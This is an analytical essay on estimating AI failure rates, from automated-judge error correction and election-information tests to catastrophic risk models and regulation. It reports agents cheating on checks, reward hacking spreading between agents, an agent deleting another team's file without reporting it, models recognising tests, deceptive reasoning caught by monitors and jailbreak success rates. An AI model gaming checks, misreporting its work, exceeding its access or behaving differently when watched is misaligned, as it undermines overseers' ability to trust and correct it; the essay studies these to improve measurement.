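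Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate this with two invented sets of 100 notes each. In both, the judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. But it catches 45 of the 50 unsafe notes in one set and none of the five in the other.

This happens with real judges too. In a study of software that supports pediatricians, judges that had to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. Across eight designs, judges could hardly distinguish a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed, although they detected added or altered facts well. Checking each fact in the transcript against the note worked somewhat better. The agency could likewise give its judge a list of what every answer about part-time work must mention.

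The measured failure rate also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial products that write medical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Anyone reporting a failure rate from an automated judge therefore has to specify the judge's model and instructions as well as those of the system under test.

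In the study of children's medicine, panels of different judge models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did. The judges agreed more with one another than with the physicians, which suggests that they shared some mistakes.

A judge's sensitivity can also fall when the provider uses the judge to improve the system. Suppose the assistant gives 100 bad answers, of which the judge catches 90 and misses 10 that leave something out. The agency rewrites the prompt until the judge finds nothing wrong. The 10 omissions remain, so the judge's sensitivity is now zero, but the agency still enters 90% in the formula and reports almost no failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want each change tested independently of the judge, on cases that nobody used during development. Yet in a review of 49 healthcare studies that used automated judges, 13 had no human expert validate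 the judge.

### Combining human and machine labels

The agency could also combine a small number of human labels with a large number from the judge. One method starts from the failure rate that people find in the small sample, then adjusts it by comparing the judge's results on the two sets:

$$\hat\theta=\text{human rate}+\lambda\,(\text{flagged rate in the large set}-\text{flagged rate in the small set})$$

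Suppose the advisers find failures in 0.25% of 2,000 conversations. The judge flags 1.2% of the same conversations but only 1.1% of the full 100,000. The small sample may have contained slightly more failures than usual, so the method lowers the estimate. With a weight of λ = 0.5 on the judge's results, the estimate would fall by half of the 0.1 percentage point difference, to 0.20%.

This avoids the worst mistakes of relying on the judge alone, because a judge that raises many false alarms gets a small λ. The small λ also means that such a judge adds little to the precision of the estimate. With the error rates in the agency's example and a true failure rate of 0.1%, the best λ is about 0.08. Even unlimited machine labels would then reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 7%, equivalent to having 8% more human labels.

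*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using human labels to rule out implausible values for the judge's error rates. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Also grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more human labels, which is useful but not enough to measure failure rates of one in a million.

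A random sample of 3,000 conversations for checking the judge would contain about three failures, too few to estimate its sensitivity. The agency could add known failures, but the sample would then no longer resemble ordinary use. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the simple adjustment with λ = 1 becomes biased when the share of failures differs between the checking sample and the data being evaluated, while the Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

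A simpler plan is for the advisers to read everything the judge flags, plus a random sample of what it passes. In the example of 100,000 conversations, they would read the 1,089 flagged ones and confirm 90 failures. If they also read 3,000 of the others and found no failures, the upper confidence bound on the overall rate would be a little over 0.2%. Reading the same total number of conversations at random would give about the same bound, because finding no failures in 3,000 conversations doesn't rule out a fair number of missed failures among the rest. But the advisers would have 90 failures to study instead of about four, and they could see how many were serious.

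### Separate rates for grave failures

A single failure rate, like accuracy, can improve while grave errors become more common. If an update cuts trivial mistakes in 100,000 conversations from 1,000 to 500 but raises dangerous replies to suicidal users from 2 to 10, the overall rate still falls from about 1% to 0.51%.

Weighting each failure by its severity would avoid this result, but somebody would have to decide how many outdated phone numbers count as much as one dangerous reply, and readers of the final score would not see that decision. Reporting each type of failure separately, with its own definition and limit, is clearer, and aviation does this for equipment failures. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study similarly scored critical errors separately from insignificant ones.

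Reporting a separate rate for each type of failure takes more data to reach the same bounds. If the agency reports five types and wants to be 95% confident in all five upper bounds at once, it can safely calculate each bound at 99% confidence. For a type that never occurs in 5,000 conversations, this raises the bound from 0.06% to 0.09% (4.6 ÷ 5,000), a modest increase that is worth accepting to learn which failures are rare.

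The larger difficulty is that a random sample contains few situations in which a grave failure could happen. If one conversation in 2,000 involves a suicidal user, 5,000 random conversations will include two or three. The agency can learn more by testing that situation directly. If it runs 1,000 varied and realistic conversations with suicidal users and finds no dangerous reply, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% of such conversations, or 0.00015% of all conversations. The 0.3% figure is probably the better one to publish, since the smaller figure looks reassuring mainly because most people ask about something else. Both figures are valid only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

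### Which uses can support a failure rate now

Programming is the clearest case. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used tests to identify failures in model-written code. Its estimates tracked direct counts down to rates of a few in 100,000. Because no human reader or automated judge was needed, computing costs were the main limit on the number of trials. However, the rate covers only faults that the tests can detect.

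Other systems can have a meaningful failure rate if a program can check part of their output, even if the rest is free text. A program can compare a dose with a permitted range, or the assistant's answer about entitlement with the eligibility calculator. For an agent, it can check whether the right record changed and whether the agent opened a forbidden file, but not whether the agent's other choices were sensible.

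Failures are harder to count in medical notes and summaries. A provider could now report how often its notes invent a fact or omit an emergency instruction, provided that clinicians settle disputed cases and read a random sample of the notes that the judge passed. A claimed rate of around 1% is realistic, but 0.01% is not, because it would require about 30,000 notes without a failure, and the clinicians' own mistakes could easily outnumber the failures. For completeness or clarity, the provider should report a range that shows how much the reviewers differed.

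A single failure rate for a general chatbot would mean very little at present. It would combine tax advice, poems and questions about chest pain, and would depend mostly on what people asked and how strict the reviewers were. But the provider can measure how often the chatbot fails to recommend urgent care to someone who describes a heart attack. Premise 3 is therefore true of failures that people can define and recognise, but not of failure in general. Where a provider can't define the failure, it could write "not known", as drug companies do.

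## Why a rate measured in tests may not hold in use

Even when people can define and recognise a failure, a test measures only how often it happened in that test. The agency's upper bound of 0.24% applies to conversations like the 5,000 it sampled, with version 4.2 of the assistant. It may not hold if the mix of users changes, if users word their questions differently or try to trick the assistant, or if the agency updates it. Some models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. A larger sample would not solve these problems, because a confidence bound accounts only for chance in the sampling.

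### Questions change

The 2026 US midterm elections showed how quickly people's questions can change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week before mid-October, about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

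A shift like this changes the overall failure rate, which is an average weighted by how often each type of question comes up:

$$\text{overall rate}=\sum_i \text{share}_i\times\text{failure rate}_i$$

Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations about voting and 1% of all others. If voting makes up the same share of conversations as in October, the overall failure rate is 1.05%. If that share rises to 5%, the same model fails in 1.45% of conversations.

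Reporting a separate rate for voting questions avoids this problem, but the questions within a category can change too. Most people asked Claude for information, such as how to register. People asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. A failure rate measured on questions about registration would not cover those requests.

### The voting-information test

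In October 2026, researchers tested how well seven chatbots and AI search tools answered questions about voting. Gardner (2026) reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, written for Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the research. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

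Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026, reports much better figures. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of 600 prompts about elections, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Half of the prompts were harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and half were legitimate. Unlike the figures above, these measure whether Claude declined the harmful requests and helped with the legitimate ones. A helpful answer that gave an out-of-date deadline could presumably pass, so these results are weak evidence of how often Claude misinforms voters.

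The October test also differed from ordinary use. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and people may write differently to a chatbot. NPR reported in November that Anthropic thought some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. This is plausible, since some safeguards are part of the consumer product, Claude.ai. For example, when people ask about registration or polling places, Claude.ai shows a banner that directs them to a nonpartisan voting resource.

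However, the testers told NPR that they found comparable results on the web version, which weakens Anthropic's objection. A banner also doesn't correct a wrong answer, though it could reduce the harm by sending the voter to a better source.

The test also shows that failure rates can depend on the user's language. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers also asked some of the questions in Spanish. About 32% of the Spanish answers on voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An English-only test, like the agency's, would have missed this difference.

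Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes another test, by Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. In Gardner's test, 5.1% of answers across all the questions contained a clear factual error. The two tests covered different chatbots and questions, so neither figure is the error rate that voters experienced.

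### Small changes of wording

Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues, who found that minor changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. An adviser writing a test script for the benefits assistant might ask, "Am I eligible for a carer's payment?" A parent might type "my lads 9 i look after him full time do i get anything". If the assistant handles only the adviser's version reliably, a scripted test will understate the failure rate.

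The instructions a company gives a model can also affect its failure rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, where cheating included looking up a published solution. Each model worked under three sets of instructions: one that didn't mention cheating, one that asked for a legitimate solution, and one that listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The average cheating rate was 33.0% under the first set and 8.5% under the third.

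Four models cheated more when told not to. The study's 1,518 runs work out at one per model, task and set of instructions. One extra case of cheating in 23 runs raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points, so some of the increases may be due to chance. The fall in the average is more reliable, and it means a developer cannot promise a single cheating rate to customers who write their own instructions.

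### Users who try to cause a failure

A random sample of conversations shows how often ordinary users meet a failure. An attacker chooses the prompt and can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In its November 2026 contest, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. The tracker also gives a larger set of contest results, in which 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, these rates would have the following effect:

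| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% |
| 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

About a quarter of attackers who tried 100 times would therefore break even the most resistant model. In a 2025 contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on AI agents, or 3.4%. Towards AI, a technology publication, reports that attackers broke nearly every agent tested on Gray Swan's platform within 10 to 100 attempts.

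Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and differ in skill. In the larger set of results, 4,508 people averaged about 1,260 attempts each, but only 1,179 succeeded. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made 200 would have succeeded at least once. Many people probably gave up early, but differences in skill probably also help explain why so few succeeded. Once a skilled attacker publishes a method that works, others can copy it with almost no effort.

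A failure rate under attack should therefore come with the number of attempts, a description of the attackers and the time they had. For the benefits assistant, "ten experienced testers with 40 hours each obtained another claimant's details twice" would be more useful than "0.3% of attacks succeed".

The measured rate also depends on the type of attack. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had near-perfect results on the 600 prompts, but did worse when Anthropic simulated influence operations, in which an attacker works step by step over several messages. There, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

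### Updates and other agents

An update can make one kind of failure less common and another more common. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the share of replies that met the company's guidelines rose from 27% to 92% on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations related to mental health. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* shows that the hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 49% to 52% between the August and October versions. A provider that repeated only the mental health test after the update would have missed the increase in hallucinations.

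An agent's failure rate can also change without an update if it starts working with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and some cheated to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did if the record showed the cheat had been accepted.

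Cheating spread among agents even when it was caught. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested its agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they would cheat as a team. Failures would also cluster, so an upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be too low if it assumed independent runs.

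### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in Apollo's tests than in use.

At first there seemed to be stronger evidence, because GPT-5 acted deceptively less often in samples where it mentioned the test. Apollo later found that differences between the test environments explained this. An invented example shows how that can happen:

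| Environment | Mentions the test | Deceptive | Does not mention it | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10 (2%) | 500 | 10 (2%) |
| B | 20 | 2 (10%) | 980 | 98 (10%) |
| Total | 520 | 12 (2.3%) | 1,480 | 108 (7.3%) |

Within each environment, the model is equally deceptive whether or not it mentions the test. The totals across environments differ because environment A looks more like a test and also gives the model less reason to deceive. Apollo therefore no longer considers the overall pattern clear evidence that recognising a test made GPT-5 more honest.

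A provider can still calculate how much test recognition might matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of tests and never fails in those, but never mistakes ordinary use for a test. Then

$$\text{failure rate in use}=\frac{\text{failure rate in tests}}{1-a}$$

If *a* is 14%, the failure rate in use is about 16% higher than in tests, so the benefits assistant's rate would rise from 0.12% to 0.14%. If *a* is 90%, the rate in use is ten times as high as in tests. The 14% counts only cases in which GPT-5's output showed it was aware of being tested, so the true share could be larger. Using real conversations as test cases should reduce the problem, because they contain fewer clues that the model is in a test.

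### What Gray Swan's ranking shows

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, also ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

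All the models faced the same scenarios, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A company choosing between Astra and Flash for similar work has good reason to prefer Astra. Smaller gaps are weaker grounds for a choice, because each scenario counts for 4% of the average. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so the difference between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, could easily come from a single scenario.

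Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios and gave them equal weight, so these percentages are not deployment rates. Nobody knows how often a company's own tasks offer a similar opportunity to cheat. If 1 task in 200 does, and the models behave as they did in the test, Astra would cheat on 0.004% of all tasks and Flash on about 0.3%. If 1 task in 5 does, the rates would be 0.16% and 12.6%. The company's instructions could also change these rates, as instructions did in Kouremetis's study.

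Cheating can also go unnoticed. UK AISI treats the cheating rates from its tests as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

### Measuring failures in real traffic

Providers can avoid many of these problems by measuring failures in actual use. If the agency's advisers read a random sample of conversations every month, the sample reflects the current users, their own wording and the current version. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data anyway, and the FDA is considering accepting less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring.

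OpenAI has published estimates from ChatGPT traffic about people in distress:

| Sign in the conversation | Users per week | Messages | Estimated fall in replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the percentages to the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. It calculated that about 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal intent.

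These estimates cover how often the hazard arises and how much the replies improved, but they do not include a failure rate, meaning the share of replies that were still bad. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, the first case would leave 84,000 bad replies and the second 4,200. OpenAI's test results can't supply the failure rate, because the company chose difficult conversations for the tests and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

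The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI says that they may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, and that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to catch enough real cases. Clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

Anthropic found that about 0.002% of a sample of 250,000 conversations contained requests that broke its election rules, or about five conversations if the percentage applies to the whole sample. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 0.0006% to 0.005%. The figure also counts users' requests, so it doesn't show how often Claude complied.

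OpenAI has published an actual failure rate for deception. AEI, an American think tank, reports that the company found deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from its o3 model and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. An automated monitor read the models' written reasoning. It was right about 81% of the responses it flagged, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If it flagged 2.1% of responses, the corrected rate is

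$$2.1\%\times\frac{0.81}{0.84}\approx2.0\%$$

The false alarms and missed cases almost cancel out here. But this correction works only if the 81% applies to the same mix of responses. The monitor also misses any deception that leaves no trace in the written reasoning.

### Trying a new version on old conversations

A provider can look for failures with a shadow deployment, in which a new version receives copies of real inputs but users never see its answers. The agency could run version 4.3 this way for a month and have advisers check its refusals before any claimant received one.

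AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes how OpenAI takes stored, de-identified ChatGPT conversations, removes the original response and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated monitors then check for deception and other misbehaviour. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 also estimates rates of disallowed content on traffic that resembles real use.

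This method works best for a single reply. If version 4.3 asks the carer how old her son is, but her next message in the old conversation answers a different question, the rest of the transcript can't be used. An agent is even harder to test this way, because its actions would change files or records that are unchanged in the old transcript.

Privacy also limits what providers can measure. Removing names from a conversation about a disabled child may not be enough to hide who wrote it. But if the agency also removes the child's age and the family's income, its advisers can't tell whether a refusal was wrong. It could ask claimants for permission to read their conversations in full, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, so the sample might no longer be random.

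### Incident reports and alarms

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. The reports are unverified and come from public posts, largely on websites for programmers, so they probably over-represent coding. Like other incident counts, the collection does not include the total number of uses, so it cannot give a failure rate.

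A provider that also samples its traffic can estimate how much its users under-report failures. If the agency expects 1,200 wrongful refusals a year and receives 60 valid complaints about them, claimants report about 1 in 20. A later rise to 120 complaints could mean that failures had doubled, or just that a carers' charity had told people how to complain.

A drift alarm alerts the provider when a measured quantity moves outside a set range. An alarm on users' questions can react quickly because nobody has to judge the answers. A random sample of 1,000 US conversations with Claude would have included about 5 on elections in October and more than 50 on Election Day. When such an alarm goes off, the provider's earlier test may no longer represent what people ask, though the chatbot isn't necessarily failing more often.

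An alarm on failures is slower. Suppose the agency's advisers read 1,000 random conversations a week, which takes about 83 hours. At a failure rate of 0.12%, they should find about one wrongful refusal a week. If the alarm goes off when they find five in a week, it will give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the failure rate jumps to 0.6%, above the agency's limit, the alarm has a 71% chance of going off in the first week. But if the rate only doubles to 0.24%, the alarm will take about ten weeks on average, and by then the assistant will have wrongly turned away more than 400 people.

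## Estimating catastrophic risk from frontier models

The agency's alarm works because wrongful refusals happen every week. Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, have not yet caused a catastrophe such as a mass-casualty attack, so there is no observed rate to work from. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If each year counts as one independent trial, four years without a catastrophe give a 95% upper confidence bound of 53% on the annual probability of one, which is too high to be useful. Even that bound assumes that the chatbots of 2023 were as dangerous as the models of 2026.

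Any lower figure has to come from a risk model, which breaks a catastrophe down into steps and gives each step a probability.

### Four steps to a blackout

In an invented example, an analyst wants the probability that criminals will use a language model this year to black out a national power grid and kill more than 50 people. Four things have to happen:

1. A capable group attempts the attack.
2. If it does, the language model helps despite its safeguards.
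3. If the model helps, the group gains control of the grid's equipment.
4. If it gains control, the blackout lasts long enough to kill more than 50 people.

The analyst multiplies the four probabilities. Experts judge that each lies somewhere between 1% and 10%, which sounds fairly precise, but the product runs from

$$0.01^4=10^{-8}\qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.1^4=10^{-4}$$

That is anything from once in 100 million years to once in 10,000 years.

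The ends of this range are unlikely if the experts' errors are independent, because all four judgements would have to be wrong in the same direction. If every value between 1% and 10% is equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the products fall between about 1 in 9 million and 1 in 110,000, which narrows the range from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of about 80. But the errors probably aren't independent, because someone who underrates the language model will underestimate both how easily criminals can get around its safeguards and how much it helps them afterwards.

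The analyst also has to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Perhaps only 1% of all criminal groups could take over a grid, but the groups that get useful help from a model are likely to be more skilled than average. Using 1% for the third step would then underestimate the risk.

The product also covers only one route to one catastrophe. Adding more routes raises the total, and the analyst can't add a route that nobody has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed in 2010 how much this kind of mistake can matter. If *A* means that the analysis is sound and *X* is the catastrophe, then

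$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(X\mid\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the analysis gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that it is badly flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so more work on the four steps would hardly change that estimate unless it also exposed a flaw.

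### How experts supply the numbers

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has done much of the recent work on quantitative risk models for AI. Its 2025 paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, starts with the baseline risk, which is the risk if nobody used language models. Analysts estimate it from historical frequencies and case studies where they can, then estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk that language models add. For example, if the baseline risk of a blackout is one in a million a year and language models raise it to three in a million, the marginal risk is two in a million. Experts may know that a model roughly triples the risk even if they are unsure of the baseline. But scenarios in which AI escapes human control have no such baseline.

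SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer was paying attention by asking a cybersecurity specialist to review 12 probabilities, three of which it had replaced with false figures and false reasons. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 40% of false figures would catch all three 6% of the time. The result also means less if the specialist objected to many of the genuine figures. Nor does recognising bad estimates show that an expert can supply good ones.

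In a companion study, SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts used a Delphi process, in which they made estimates separately, saw each other's reasoning and then revised their answers. Language models also acted as simulated experts. Both groups estimated how the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, their chance of success and the damage would change with a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the resulting ranges and combined them to produce a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure. The study found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets. The simulated experts are a weak point, because an error in a language model's assessment of what language models can do would affect every step.

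Benchmarks help because they measure at least part of a step in a risk model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes that each measurable step should eventually have its own test under realistic conditions, so that analysts rely less on opinion. Building the risk model can also show which step matters most. For example, if attackers without AI nearly always get stuck while moving through a victim's network, evaluators should test how well an AI model performs that step.

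In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if such a model existed but there were strict safeguards on models and on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts expected models to need at least another five years to match the virologists, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so when researchers ran the test.

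Medians hide how much people disagree. In 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six conditional steps:

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx5\%$$

Reviewers who had read the same argument gave probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to above 77%. The argument covers all future AI, so these figures don't apply to any model now in use. But the range shows that informed people can still disagree widely after a question is divided into steps.

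### Should there be a numerical limit?

The best argument for a numerical limit is that it can be divided among the steps. In the blackout example, suppose a regulator allows a risk of one in a million a year, and the three steps that don't involve the safeguards each have a probability of 5%. The highest acceptable probability that the safeguards fail is then

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.05^3}=0.8\%$$

Nobody can test a limit of one catastrophe in a million years, but about 375 independent simulated attacks without a failure would support a limit of 0.8% on the safeguards. If each of the other three probabilities were 10% instead of 5%, the safeguards would have to meet a limit of 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 simulated attacks without a failure. Both calculations count a whole criminal campaign as one simulated attack, because attackers can try again after a refusal.

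*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that standard measures would let people compare the risks of different systems. It recommends building scenarios and estimating probabilities as one process, because a scenario written without numbers in mind may contain steps whose probabilities nobody can estimate. It also acknowledges that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list every scenario.

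Few companies have set limits of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and almost none of the companies stated numerically how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative methods, so their criteria unsurprisingly reward such methods.

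Critics object that such figures are falsely precise. An analyst who puts each step at 1% instead of 5% lowers the estimated blackout risk by a factor of 625, and outsiders would struggle to prove either figure wrong. A company under pressure to release a model could meet almost any limit this way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A model may also score well on alignment tests because training taught it to do well on them.

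The history of nuclear power supports both sides of the dispute. In 1975, a US government study estimated the probability of reactor accidents by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to them. Reviewers in 1978 could not tell whether the results were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979, the nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents, so it was useful even though its overall estimates were unreliable. Regulators later returned to the method, and they still ask experts for probabilities where records are too sparse to calculate them.

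Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a compromise for AI in 2024. Companies would use a limit on risk to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without stronger safeguards, then base release decisions mainly on those capabilities, which are easier to test. This seems the most sensible use of risk estimates at present. An estimate of total risk that was wrong by a factor of 100 would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, but companies can still use the calculation to see which safeguard to improve.

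### What the EU and US rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and decide which tiers are acceptable. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm.

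The tiers have to be measurable, but the estimate of risk can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples include the rating "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. A company could therefore measure exactly how many hacking tasks its model completes and still rate the resulting risk only as "moderate".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers large developers of frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition quantifies severity but not probability. Developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, but neither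 has to include a failure rate.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This may discourage developers from giving numerical estimates. If a developer states that the risk is below one in 100,000 when its own analysts estimated one in 1,000, the statement is plainly misleading. A claim that the risk is "low" is much harder to disprove, so a cautious lawyer would probably prefer it.

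New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have relied on a judgement of what was reasonable rather than a maximum probability.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors' contracts may begin a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against. Days before the signing, Cotra had warned that talk of auditing was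 premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What has to be measurable | Can the risk itself be put in words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Risk tiers | Yes |
| SB 53 | In force | No set quantity | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Due on 1 January 2027 | No set quantity | Yes |
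| White House Accord | Voluntary | Standards due on 31 January 2027 | Not yet known |

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have to check which definition a claim about risk uses. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, that the document places no binding conditions on the use of models inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

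### How Anthropic reached "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would sabotage powerful organisations as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for a closely related risk, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither phrase has a number attached, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by half or a hundredfold.

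The new rating comes with a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had by 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It considers eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or secretly spoiling safety research. For each type of misalignment, the risk is a product:

$$\text{risk}=\text{probability that it exists}\times\text{harm if it exists}\times\text{share of the harm not prevented}$$

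The structure resembles the blackout example, but Anthropic uses verbal ratings rather than numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post, collects the ratings. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in particular situations.

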